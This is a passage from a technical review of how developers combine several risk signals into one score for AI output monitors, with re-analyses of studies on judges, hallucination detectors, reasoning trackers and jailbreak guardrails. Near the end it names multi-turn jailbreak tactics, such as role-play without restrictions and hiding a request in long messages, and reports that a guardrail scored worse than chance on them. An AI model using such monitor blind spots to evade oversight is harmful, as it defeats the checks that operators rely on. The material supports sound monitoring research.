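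Shrinkage helps when there are too few labels, but it doesn't correct for correlated judges. Li tested the model with 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs with objectively correct answers. The one-coin sum chose the right response 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a majority vote, but its probabilities were worse. Its log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer), was 1.224, where lower is better. Using the share of votes as the probability scored 0.568, and a constant 50% scores 0.693. Double counting produces this pattern of better decisions and worse probabilities. With only the three most accurate judges, accuracy rose to 80.3% and log loss fell to 0.501.

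Li corrects the summed log-odds by fitting a slope and a constant, as developers do when they calibrate a single score. A further step, beta calibration, allows different slopes for confident scores at the low and high ends. Li reports that this step reduced the full panel's log loss on JudgeBench to 0.016, slightly lower than with only the best three or five judges, and concludes that developers should calibrate weak judges instead of dropping them.

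The principle is sound in theory, because a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the judges can't do worse by seeing one more vote. But the log loss of 0.016 is hard to accept. Each wrong choice has a loss of at least 0.693, so at most 2.3% of choices could be wrong, while the uncalibrated panel got 26% wrong. Calibration of this kind normally keeps the order of the scores, so it would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the errors by moving the cut-off alone. This could happen if nearly all the correct answers had the same code in the data, since calibration could then learn to predict that code almost regardless of the judges' votes. Whatever the explanation, an operator shouldn't expect calibration alone to improve a monitor this much.

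### Fitting all the weights together

Error rates describe one detector at a time, so they don't measure how often two detectors fire together, and more data doesn't fix this. The two detectors in the earlier example tend to fire together on obscure questions. A million labelled outputs would make their error rates almost exact, but adding their weights would still overstate the likelihood ratio of two alarms by a factor of 5.

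Logistic regression fits all the weights together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. On a balanced set with the same pattern of alarms, it gives each detector a weight of 1.62 instead of 2.60, with a constant of −1.00.

| Readings | Actual likelihood ratio | From error rates | From logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 7.1 | 36 | 9.4 |
| Exactly one fires | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
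| Neither fires | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

At a base rate of 2%, the joint fit puts the risk after two alarms at 16%, close to the correct 13%. Joint fitting removes most of the double counting. When exactly one detector fires, however, it is less accurate than using error rates, because each alarm has to add the same amount. Here the first alarm should add 2.27 and the second only 0.76. A product term of −1.51, applied only when both detectors fire, would make all three rows exact.

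Linear discriminant analysis also produces a weighted sum. It estimates each group's average readings and one covariance matrix for both groups, then applies the inverse-covariance formula for correlated bell curves given earlier. With six signals, it estimates 12 averages and 21 variances and covariances, whereas logistic regression fits only seven numbers and doesn't assume bell curves. Discriminant analysis can make better use of a small sample when the readings follow bell curves. Scores that pile up near 0 or 1 rarely do, so a developer would normally convert them to log-odds first.

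Joint fitting needs a data set in which every output has a reading from every signal, including the slow and expensive ones. Setting each weight separately doesn't require this, because a developer can take one detector's error rates from its own test set and another's from somewhere else.

Logistic regression can also overfit, or fit accidents of the sample. In a service with a 2% base rate, 1,000 randomly chosen outputs contain about 20 risky ones. With six signals, the regression must estimate seven numbers, six weights and the constant b, from a sample with that few risky outputs. Adding a product term for every pair of signals raises the total to 22. If some combination of weights perfectly separates the risky outputs from the rest, the best-fitting weights are infinite, so developers usually add a penalty for large weights. They can also label extra risky outputs and then correct b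 for the true base rate.

Perez-Acuna and colleagues searched numerically for the weights that ranked their candidates best. Their figures imply an AUROC of about 0.91 for these weights, compared with 0.869 for error-rate weights. But they used the same labels to choose the weights and to evaluate them. They present the result as a benchmark and don't recommend using the weights, because weights fitted this closely to one data set might not suit another.

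A penalty can also push some weights to exactly zero, which would let a developer stop computing those signals. Li tried such a penalty on raw judge votes, but no judge's weight reached zero at any penalty strength tested.

### One exponent for the whole sum

Tempering is a compromise for developers who can't fit every weight. It multiplies the summed evidence by a factor α, which is the same as raising every likelihood ratio to the power α, so people often call α an exponent.

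Murphy's forecasting system uses the form

final log-odds = prior log-odds + α × Σ (log likelihood ratio of each search result)

Murphy tried several versions of the likelihood question on 80 forecasting questions. The best α ranged from 0 to 0.35 across versions.

These α values are very low. The method caps each likelihood ratio at 21, which shrinks to 2.9 when α is 0.35 and to 1.16 when α is 0.05. Overlap between search results can't alone explain a best value of 0.05, because the system takes at most ten steps per question, and even if ten results were exact copies of one another, the right α would be 0.1. The likelihood ratios, which come from a language model's ratings of how typical each search result is, must also have been inflated or unreliable.

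One version supports this reading. It asked the language model to rate each result in light of the raw results of all earlier searches. The best α was 0, so the system did best when it ignored the ratings and kept its prior. Accurate ratings would already have allowed for repetition, as the chain rule does, and the best α would have been near 1. Versions that supplied a written summary of the evidence so far did better, usually with a best α of 0.35. Murphy chose every α on the same 80 questions he used to score it, so even these modest results would probably be somewhat worse on new questions.

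He also tried a factor that varies by question. The system averages the log-odds from several independent attempts at a forecast and multiplies the average by a number that falls as the attempts disagree more, which pulls disputed forecasts towards 50%. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on questions left out of the fitting, selected a factor of 1, so the adjustment brought no benefit there.

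A developer can also fix the exponent in advance. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, asks a language model for the probabilities that a stock market is in one of four states, from "risk-on" to "crisis", and combines them with a forecast based on the previous day's estimate:

new probability of a state ∝ (forecast probability) × (model's probability)^η

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The exponent η lies between 0, which removes the language model's influence, and 1, which leaves its output unchanged. Dixon chooses η before the run to discount overconfidence and suggests that a fuller treatment would estimate it from data. He also proves that the formula gives the best trade-off between staying close to the forecast and agreeing with the model, where η sets how much agreement matters.

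With two states, the rule adds the forecast's log-odds to η times the log-odds of the model's output. If the forecast risk is 20%, the model's output is 80% and η is 0.5, the result is 33%. With η at 1, it would be 50%.

In a risk monitor, this formula would count the base rate twice if the model's output already included it. Tempering would reduce this error but not remove it. The monitor should first subtract the log-odds of the model's own base rate, as with any other detector that outputs a probability, and then apply η to the difference.

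### Tuning on a user's own graded answers

UQLM, Bouchard and Chauhan's open-source toolkit for detecting hallucinations, combines several confidence scores in a weighted average. A user grades a set of a model's answers as right or wrong, and the software looks for the weights that make the average perform best on those answers. Bouchard and Chauhan report that the tuned average typically beat the individual scores.

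Tuning sets the weights from the user's own questions, so the user doesn't have to assume that a benchmark resembles their service. It also partly handles near-duplicate scorers, because the search can give the pair a suitable combined weight, and how it splits that weight hardly matters. But an average with no negative weights can't subtract one signal from another to remove noise they share.

The choice of what to optimise matters as much as the weights. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks outputs, so a user who chooses weights to maximise it still has to calibrate the weighted average of the signals before treating it as a probability.

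Chance also has a large effect on results from a small graded set. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045. If the user tries hundreds of weightings, the apparent advantage of the best one will tend to be partly noise, so the user should set aside some graded answers for a final test.

### Fixed and fitted weights in one system

The closest published case to log-odds fusion for language model outputs includes both a sum with fixed weights and one with fitted weights. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies agents that look up several items, choose one and then describe it. An agent may choose the right laptop but report another laptop's battery life, or say the laptop meets the user's requirements when nothing the agent read supports that. The risk label is whether a claim about the chosen item has this kind of error.

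Both versions start with a linear probe, which reads the agent's hidden state just before it writes the claimed value. They add a second signal from a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the hidden state makes more likely by approximating the model's remaining layers with a linear formula.

The fixed version needs no fitted weights:

score = logit(probe's probability of an error) + ln(lens probability of words for the attribute)

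In this score, a high probability for the words that name the attribute, such as "battery life" or "colour", counts towards an error. The first term is a log-odds, but the second is the logarithm of a probability, not of a likelihood ratio. The second term can never be positive, so the sum tends to be far below zero. The score ranks claims well, but it can't be read directly as a probability of error. One threshold that Zhu and colleagues selected was −8.8, which would correspond to a risk of 0.015% if the score were a true log-odds, yet 136 of the 148 test claims above it (92%) were wrong.

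The fitted version is closer to the theory. Its second signal is the lens probability π of the value that the agent saw for the chosen item. This enters as ln[(1 − π)/π], so a low probability raises the risk. Zhu and colleagues first rescale each signal with a fitted slope and constant. They then derive the form of the weighted sum by assuming two bell curves with a shared covariance matrix, as in linear discriminant analysis. They train the probe on 393 labelled claims, rescale the signals on 289 and fit the combination on 288.

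The test set had 274 claims from a shopping task, 156 of them wrong. Precision in the table is the share of flagged claims that were wrong, with each threshold set to catch about 91.7% of the errors.

| Score | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.888 | 77.3% |
| Lens alone (attribute words) | 0.894 | 64.7% |
| Fixed sum | 0.962 | 90.5% |
| Fitted combination | 0.898 | 77.7% |

The fixed sum clearly outperforms the fitted combination, but this doesn't show that fixed weights are better, because the two versions use different second signals and the fitted version's signal was usually missing. It was available for only 48 of the 274 test claims, so the other 226 were scored by the rescaled probe alone. Only 23 of the 289 claims set aside for rescaling had the signal. Zhu and colleagues note that their results don't isolate the effect of either the signal or the combination rule.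 A clean test would compare the fixed sum with a fitted combination of the probe and the attribute signal on the same claims.

The fixed sum shows that two signals of similar quality can complement each other well when both have a weight of 1. But this depends on their scales. If another training run produced a more confident probe, with log-odds twice as large, the same formula would give the probe twice as much influence, even if it ranked claims no better than before.

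The fixed version also needs labelled data, both to train the probe and to set the threshold. Two validation sets produced thresholds of −8.8 and −12.7. Using the lower one raised the share of errors caught from 87% to 94% but reduced precision from 92% to 84%.

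## Experiments comparing fused scores with single signals

In the shopping-agent experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the fixed sum had an AUROC 0.07 higher than the better of its two signals. Most controlled comparisons find much smaller gains, and some find losses. A fused score can also rank outputs well while giving poor probabilities, or the reverse, so a study's result can depend on which measure it uses.

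### Which single signal to beat

The gain from combining signals depends heavily on which single signal is used for comparison. *BEACON* (2026), a learned detector that uses 31 features such as agreement between samples and stability under rewording, reports an AUROC of 0.812, which is 0.23 higher than semantic entropy alone. But semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on these questions, so almost any useful second signal would have produced a large gain. BEACON's AUROCs on individual datasets range from 0.54 to 0.75, all below its overall score. Some datasets produce more wrong answers than others, so part of the overall score probably comes from recognising which dataset a question belongs to, which doesn't help an operator whose questions all come from one service.

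*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) makes a stricter comparison by testing a combined score against the stronger of its two component detectors. One detector uses perturbations to measure how much an answer depends on particular parts of the input, and the other is a hidden-state probe. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a logistic regression combining the two slightly outperformed the stronger detector on answers from all three models, by 0.011 for Llama, 0.014 for Mistral and 0.004 for Qwen.

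In that experiment, the researchers trained the combiner only on predictions for examples the detectors had not been trained on. They split the training data into five parts, trained the detectors on four, recorded their predictions on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Using predictions on the detectors' own training examples is a common error. A detector looks more reliable on those examples than it will be on new ones, so the combiner would give it too much weight.

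A large gain can also come from something other than fusion. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), no single signal scored above 0.641 at marking hallucinated tokens, while a model with 33 features reached 0.840. Classifiers that judged each token separately scored 11 points lower than that model, so more than half of the 20-point gain apparently came from modelling the sequence of tokens. The model also reads the text in both directions, so it uses words that a live monitor would not have yet.

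### Slightly better ranking, no new guarantees

Kotte compared fused scores with single signals on a wider range of tasks: finding names in text, answering trivia and multiple-choice questions, and extracting structured data. The signals included token probabilities and agreement between samples. Kotte fitted a logistic regression on separate data to predict whether each output would meet an error target, then used its prediction as the fused score.

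Fusion raised AUROC in 23 of 34 configurations. The average gain was 0.004, the median 0.006 and the largest 0.062. The largest loss was 0.154, on a small set of humanities questions where the regression had overfitted. An operator with few labelled outputs therefore risks a loss in AUROC far larger than the typical gain.

The strengths of the individual signals help explain the small gain. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, agreement between samples had an average AUROC of 0.816, and the token margin, a measure of the model's confidence in each token, had 0.616. If both signals were normally distributed and independent within each class, the best combination would reach only 0.828. If their within-class correlation were 0.33, the weaker signal would add nothing. Kotte's pooled correlations, given earlier, were mostly around this level or higher, so combining the signals could probably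 add little.

Kotte also tested whether fusion helps an operator guarantee a maximum error rate. The system releases answers that score above a threshold and withholds the rest. It receives a certificate if a statistical test on labelled data shows, with 90% confidence, that the average error among released answers is below the target. Whenever a fused score earned a certificate, at least one single score could too. In the two cases where a fused score earned one under the most powerful test, it reduced the share of withheld answers by only about 1.9 percentage points.

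Two obstacles to certification have little to do with how the signals are combined. One is the model's own error rate. If the average error is μ, the target is α and the system withholds a share w of its outputs, the withheld outputs can account for at most w of the total error and the released ones for at most α(1 − w). Therefore

w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 24% when finding names in news text. To meet a 10% error target, a system with a perfect risk score would still have to withhold 15.6% of those outputs, and one with a less accurate score would have to withhold more. On the open questions in the NQ dataset, where the smaller models had an average error of 80%, the minimum that must be withheld is 78%.

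The other obstacle is the number of labelled examples. The simplest of Kotte's three tests adds a safety margin of √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)] to the measured error, where n is the number of calibration answers above the threshold and δ is 10%. With 100 such answers, the margin is 12 percentage points, so the test can't certify a 10% target even if all 100 are right. It needs at least 150 answers with no errors. The other two tests use labelled data more efficiently, but the better one certified only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target in the main experiment.

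### The same evidence with and without fusion

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, who works at a legal AI company, isolates the fusion step by giving different combination rules the same evidence. The task is to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case, not to monitor a model's output. The structure is similar, though, because a language model scores each paragraph of a case from 0 to 1 and a formula combines the scores.

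Saka tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 200 cases, half of which contained violations. Each model also gave a single estimate for the whole case. Each cell in the table shows the Opus figure first, then the GPT-5.5 figure.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate for the whole case | 0.830 / 0.851 | 0.197 / 0.207 | 0.158 / 0.205 |
| Fused paragraph scores | 0.816 / 0.783 | 0.451 / 0.453 | 0.457 / 0.463 |
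| Average of paragraph scores | – | 0.205 / 0.212 | 0.160 / 0.125 |

Fusion did not improve the ranking, and the apparent losses are also uncertain because the margins of error were about 0.05 or more on each side. Fusion much more clearly harmed the probabilities. Their Brier score was considerably worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time on a balanced set. Averaging the same paragraph scores kept the calibration close to that of the whole-case estimate.

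One of Saka's cases shows how the log-odds rule went wrong. The court found a violation, and Opus's scores for the nine paragraphs all leaned towards one (0.56, 0.58, 0.70 twice, 0.81, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.97 twice), but the rule gave a probability of 12%. It used a base rate of 89.8%, the share of violations in the training cases, and subtracted the log-odds of that rate from the log-odds of every score after the first. But Opus had scored each paragraph on the facts alone, without starting from that rate, so the rule counted a score of 0.70 as evidence against a violation because it was below 0.898.

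The log-odds of the nine scores add up to 15.42. Subtracting 2.18 eight times leaves −1.98, a probability of 12%. Saka describes the error as a pull towards the more common outcome, but here the formula moved the estimate towards the less common one.

Correcting the base rate would not have been enough. If the rule had used 50% as the starting point for every score, the total would have stayed at 15.42, a probability of almost 100%. That is also too confident, because nine paragraphs about one dispute are not nine independent pieces of evidence. Saka's remedy was to multiply the evidence by 1/√K, where K is the number of paragraphs. With the original base rate and a factor of one third, this gives a probability of 69%, while a simple average gives 79%.

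The fused scores in the table also include Dempster–Shafer combination, another rule for merging uncertain evidence, so the table doesn't measure log-odds addition alone. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, with a word-frequency model scoring the paragraphs, the AUROC was 0.541 for Dempster–Shafer, 0.817 for adding log-odds and 0.834 for averaging. Removing the faulty Dempster–Shafer rule would therefore make fusion competitive in ranking, but still no better than averaging.

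### Why abstaining can help when ranking doesn't

Saka found a more favourable result for fusion when the system could send uncertain cases to a person. Deciding only the confident cases, instead of every case, lowered the error rate by 31 to 35 percentage points with fusion and by 11 to 17 points with an average of the same scores. Abstaining helped about twice as much with fusion, although fusion had not improved the AUROC.

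These findings don't contradict each other, because AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a system that abstains acts only on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose two scores rank eight outputs, four risky (R) and four safe (S):

| | Ranking, highest risk first | AUROC | Errors when deciding all eight | Errors when deciding only the top two and bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | R R S S R R S S | 0.75 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
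| Score Y | S R R R R S S S | 0.75 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

Deciding all eight means calling the top four risky and the bottom four safe. X and Y have the same AUROC, but abstaining lowers X's error rate from 50% to zero and leaves Y's at 25%. X gains more partly because its extreme scores are reliable and partly because its error rate without abstaining was higher.

In Saka's experiment, the poor starting point seems to explain much of the difference. At one confidence setting, with Dempster–Shafer removed, the results were:

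| Model and method | Cases decided automatically | Wrong automatic decisions, as a share of all cases | Wrong automatic decisions, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, whole-case estimate | 50.6% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Opus, fused | 21.5% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, whole-case estimate | 59.3% | 7.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, fused | 21.6% | 4.3% | 20% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Fusion let fewer errors through because it decided fewer than half as many cases, but a larger share of its automatic decisions were wrong. A fair comparison would set each method's threshold so that both decided the same share of cases, then count the errors.

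Kotte's result is also compatible with Saka's. Kotte tested whether the error rate among released answers could meet a fixed target, whereas Saka measured how far the error rate fell. An error rate that starts high can fall a lot and still be well above a 10% target.

Saka then recalibrated the fused score and set separate thresholds for the two outcomes. On the 1,000 cases, the tuned system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided, up from 85.9% before tuning, but it decided 14% of cases, down from 29%. Always predicting a violation would have been right on 89.8%. The improvement is not clear evidence for fusion either, because Saka considers the simple average an equally good input. The system also missed its target for the less common outcome in 46% of the random splits, against an intended 5%, because each split had too few such cases for calibration.

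### Multiplying compared with adding

In *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to combine a local and a global signal without labelled data. The local signal, L, measures uncertainty at the model's least certain tokens. The global signal, S, measures how widely the hidden states spread across different directions as the model writes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The multiplied score is (1 + S) × L, and the added score is S + L.

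Averaged over three models and six benchmarks, the multiplied score had an AUROC of 0.676 and the added score 0.621. The best of four existing baselines, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, had 0.655. Medina and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from multiplication.

However, the comparison may put the added score at a disadvantage. In the paper's notation, L is negative, and uncertainty increases as L becomes more negative or S becomes higher. Suppose two answers both have an L of −0.5, but the first has an S of 0.2 and the second has an S of 0.8. The multiplied scores are −0.6 and −0.9, so the second answer correctly appears more uncertain. The added scores are −0.3 and +0.3, so it appears less uncertain. If the software follows the printed formula, the two signals offset each other in the added score. A fair test would subtract S from L and try different weights,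 since the signals may not have comparable scales.

Ranking answers by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, here ln(1 + S) + ln|L|. Since 1 + S lies between 1 and 2, the global signal S can reverse the order of two answers only if their local uncertainties |L| differ by less than a factor of two. The product therefore depends mainly on the local signal and performs worse when that signal is weak. On Arabic questions answered by Qwen, the multiplied score reached 0.556, while a baseline built on the model's attention patterns reached 0.610 on its own.

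Neither version is log-odds fusion, because neither converts its signals to likelihood ratios. The main comparison also has no row for the local signal alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.021 gain over the best baseline came from adding the global signal.

### Tracking risk while the model writes

The experiments above scored finished outputs. Song and colleagues studied the harder problem of predicting whether a mathematical solution will reach the right answer when it is only partly written. Their method, Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking, is the two-state tracker described earlier. It adds a weight of evidence for each new reading and allows for switches between a reliable and an unreliable state.

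They tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems at five difficulty levels), the 2025 AIME (an American high-school competition), and RIMO-N (olympiad problems). Most of the solutions came from Qwen3-14B and from Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The tracker received an average of 17 to 44 readings per solution. The calibration and test data had no questions in common.

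One version of the tracker used only a numerical score, such as token entropy or a probe's output. Another used text markers found by simple word matching, such as "wait" or "mistake" for a correction and "double-check" for verification. The table shows AUROC differences from the best standard baseline, such as a moving average or a combination of score and length. Brier differences are relative to a moving average, and negative values are better.

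| Problems and model | Score only, AUROC | Score only, Brier | Text markers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 level 1, 1.5B | −0.004 | −0.026 | +0.031 |
| MATH-500 level 5, 7B | +0.017 | −0.156 | +0.110 |
| GSM8K, 7B | −0.007 | −0.010 | +0.056 |
| RIMO-N, DeepSeek 14B | −0.043 | −0.163 | +0.030 |
| AIME 2025, 14B | −0.107 | −0.182 | −0.004 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen3-14B | −0.024 | −0.123 | −0.021 |

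The text column gives the result for either general text markers or the narrower set that tracks self-verification. In the main experiment, score-only tracking improved the Brier score in all nine settings but AUROC in only one. This is plausible because the tracker calibrates its readings on labelled solutions, while a raw moving average may be badly scaled. The Brier advantage was smaller or absent in several settings when the comparison was a calibrated version of the latest reading, but it was still clear in two, with differences of −0.074 and −0.061.

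Text markers contributed new information on the hardest MATH problems, but a simpler method could use some of it. When Song and colleagues gave a logistic regression the same scores, lengths and markers, the tracker's lead fell from 0.110 to 0.069. These leads also somewhat overstate the tracker's advantage, because the stricter comparison uses whichever version of the tracker did best on each test split. On RIMO-N with the DeepSeek model, a fixed version using self-verification markers had an AUROC 0.10 lower than that of the logistic regression.

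The AIME results show no gain in ranking for any kind of signal. Baselines that use length are strong on such problems because shorter solutions are more often right. But the experiment was also imprecise. The 95% interval for one comparison ran from −0.28 to +0.36, which does not rule out a large effect in either direction.

For a live monitor, early accuracy matters as much as final accuracy. On the hardest MATH problems, a version combining a score with markers was no better than guessing after 5% of the solution (AUROC 0.50), when stopping the model would have saved the most computation. Its AUROC rose to 0.59 after 25%, 0.73 after 75% and 0.79 at the end. On RIMO-N, stopping flagged solutions would have avoided about half of the computation spent on wrong answers, but it would also have stopped 45% to 51% of the solutions that would have been right.

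### Why successive readings overlap

At any point in a solution, the tracker may receive both a score and a text marker. Song and colleagues define two ways to combine them. The multiplied version assumes that the score and marker are independent given the state, so it adds their weights of evidence. The joint version measures how common each pair of score level and marker is in each state. With ten score levels and seven markers, it needs 70 frequencies per state instead of 17, but it can detect, for example, that the word "wait" usually appears where entropy is already high.

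The paper reports that a joint version using hidden-state clusters and self-verification markers beat the standard baselines on RIMO-N with both models. But it gives no figures that compare the two versions directly, so the experiments don't show whether the larger table is worth the extra data.

Even a perfect joint table would not correct for correlation between successive readings. Each reading covers all the text so far, so an average entropy or a probe score barely changes from one reading to the next. Readings from separate passages would still be correlated, because a difficult question can raise the entropy throughout a solution, including one that reaches the correct answer.

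The cost can be large. Suppose the within-class correlation between neighbouring readings is ρ and falls by the same factor with each further step. For signals that follow bell curves, T equally informative readings are then worth

[T − (T − 2)ρ]/(1 + ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between neighbouring readings | Worth of 40 readings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 independent readings |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 |
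| 0.99 | 1.2 |

If each of 40 readings adds 0.2 to the log-odds, their sum is 8. At a base rate of 50%, that gives a risk of 99.97%. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, the correct total is about 0.61, which gives a risk of about 65%.

The tracker's switching step limits this build-up, but the correction is only approximate because its settings represent how often a solution becomes reliable or unreliable, not how much the readings overlap. Song and colleagues also compared the tracker with a version that used only the last readings, without accumulating evidence. Judging by the 95% intervals, accumulation clearly helped in only one of eight such comparisons, where it raised AUROC by 0.116 for hidden-state clusters on GSM8K.

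### One signal with a calibrated threshold

Schirmer and colleagues use a monitor that follows one signal and raises an alarm the first time a reading crosses a fixed threshold, without accumulating evidence. They set the threshold by risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled outputs to keep a chosen error rate below a limit.

To limit false alarms, the operator collects n safe outputs and finds how many would trigger an alarm at any point under each possible threshold. The simpler method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

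(number of safe outputs flagged + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 10%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. Each complete output counts as one example, however many readings it contains, so correlation between successive readings does not weaken the guarantee.

This method keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. A stricter method uses an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate instead of the measured rate. Its threshold meets the limit for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, but it misses more unsafe outputs.

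Both guarantees limit the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags, and they hold only if new outputs resemble the calibration data. They don't limit how many unsafe outputs the monitor misses, so even a signal made of random numbers could satisfy them. The operator can instead use the same method to limit missed detections.

The guarantee also does not give the probability that a particular alarm is right. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe ones. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, it flags 18 unsafe outputs and 98 safe ones, so about 16% of its alarms are right. A calibrated log-odds score would include the base rate, so a reviewer could get this probability directly from the score.

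In the experiments, the simple threshold performed about as well as e-valuators, which are more complex monitors that estimate the distribution of the signal at every step and test the accumulated evidence. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators found more wrong solutions, but much later than the threshold monitors, which flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. One type of e-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at the two strictest settings.

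The quality of the signal had a larger effect than the choice of monitor. On FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless responses, a classifier trained to judge partial text caught nearly all the harmful ones. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught less than 80%, even at the most permissive false-alarm limits. The trained verifier described earlier also far outperformed token probabilities on Mistral's mathematics. None of the fused scores in the stricter comparisons above improved results by as much, though the studies use different measures.

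An operator can also set a risk-controlled threshold on a fused score. Kotte proves that the guarantee still holds if the operator fits the fusion weights and chooses the threshold on separate data. Double counting would not break the guarantee, because the method requires only a consistent score, not a correct probability. Schirmer and colleagues leave combining signals to future work, so their experiments don't show whether a fused score would catch more unsafe outputs at the same false-alarm rate.

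## Whether fixed weights carry over to other models and tasks

A developer sets fixed weights once and then uses them unchanged for new models, tasks or users. The weights stay correct only if every signal behaves as it did where the developer measured it, on both risky and safe outputs. Published tests suggest that this condition often fails. A signal that works well on one model can be nearly useless on another, and some signals reverse, so that a high reading becomes evidence of safety rather than risk.

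### What has to stay the same

The base rate is the easiest thing to correct. Suppose a developer builds the monitor from the Suez Canal example for a service where 2% of answers are false, then moves it to a model where only 0.2% are false. If the likelihood ratios stay the same, the three readings still add 2.48 to the log-odds. But the starting log-odds drop from −3.89 to −6.21, so the risk falls from 19.7% to 2.3%.

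A change in a signal's error rates does more damage. The moderate detector in the earlier tables fires on 60% of false answers and 10% of true ones, so an alarm adds 1.79 to the score. Suppose that on a new model it fires on 60% of false answers and 40% of true ones, perhaps because the new model's answers are all worded more hesitantly. An alarm should then add only ln 1.5, or 0.41, and silence should subtract 0.41 instead of 0.81. Adjusting the base rate can't fix both, because answers with an alarm need a starting point 1.39 lower and answers without one need a starting point 0.41 higher.

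A detector's error rates can also change because the mix of errors changes, even if it responds to each kind of error as before. Suppose a detector fires on 90% of wrong dates, 10% of invented citations and 5% of true answers. If false answers are an equal mix of wrong dates and invented citations, it fires on 50% of them, and an alarm adds 2.30 to the log-odds. If the next task produces nine invented citations for every wrong date, it fires on only 18% of false answers, and an alarm should add 1.28. The error rates of a detector of harmful requests change in the same way when attackers switch methods.

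The overlap between signals can also change, which makes the total wrong even if each signal's error rates are still correct. The experiments below test weighted averages, single signals and learned detectors. None of them applies a full log-odds sum unchanged to a new setting, so they show how often the conditions for reuse fail, but not how much accuracy such a sum would lose.

### A weighted average on new conversations

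*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* includes the most direct test of fixed weights. The system looks for conversations that become harmful gradually through messages that each seem acceptable. It measures how far a conversation has drifted from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often. Its score is a weighted average of these signals, not a sum of log-odds, with default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

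On the first version of the benchmark, which had three kinds of attack, the default weights gave an AUROC of 0.598. The AUROC fell to 0.569 when the researchers paraphrased the conversations, and to 0.523, which is close to guessing, when they also added two more kinds of attack. Retuning the weights on this last version raised it to 0.784. But the best weights were 0 for drift, 0.05 for disclosure and 0.95 for the refusal trend, so the retuned score hardly combines the signals.

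Performance varied much more between attacks than these overall figures suggest. With the default weights, on the version with five attacks, the results were:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gradually wearing down the model's refusals | 0.997 |
| Splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions | 0.941 |
| Collecting facts about a person one at a time | 0.417 |
| Having the model play a character without restrictions | 0.268 |
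| Hiding the request among long harmless messages | 0.255 |

On the last three kinds of attack, the score did worse than guessing.

The drift signal seems to have caused the failure on fact-collecting attacks, where the AUROC on the first benchmark was only 0.159. The researchers instead blame the choice of harmless conversations. These were about famous people such as Marie Curie, so they contained more recognizable names than the attacks and looked like larger disclosures. But removing the disclosure signal lowered the AUROC to zero, while removing the drift signal raised it to 0.678. Drift alone also scored zero on these attacks, but 0.992 and 1.000 on the other two kinds, so no single weight on drift, positive or negative, could suit all three. This reversal may be partly an accident of how the researchers wrote the conversations, but a developer who tuned the weights on only the other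 two kinds would not have seen it.

The last test used 750 attack conversations written by people and 222 ordinary chats. The weighted average had an AUROC of 0.063, so in almost every pair of an attack and an ordinary chat, it rated the ordinary chat as riskier. A small neural network trained only on the artificial conversations had an AUROC of 0.919. But the threshold the researchers set for it to catch 90% of the artificial attacks caught only 21% of the human-written ones.

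### The same signal on four models

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested one signal on four open models. At each token, they averaged the model's scores for words typical of a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and subtracted the average for words typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". They used this margin to predict whether an attack would get a harmful answer. They tested each model on three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests per kind. The table compares the margin, averaged over the whole answer, with a hidden-state signal they built separately for each model.

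| Model | AUROC of the word margin | AUROC of the hidden-state signal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.684 | 0.905 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.551 | 0.728 |

The best weights for the two signals would therefore differ between models. If both signals were normally distributed and independent within each group, then after scaling them to the same spread, the margin should get about 1.4 times the weight of the hidden-state signal on Llama and about a fifth of its weight on Qwen. Using the Llama weights on Qwen would give most of the influence to the margin, which is barely better than guessing on that model.

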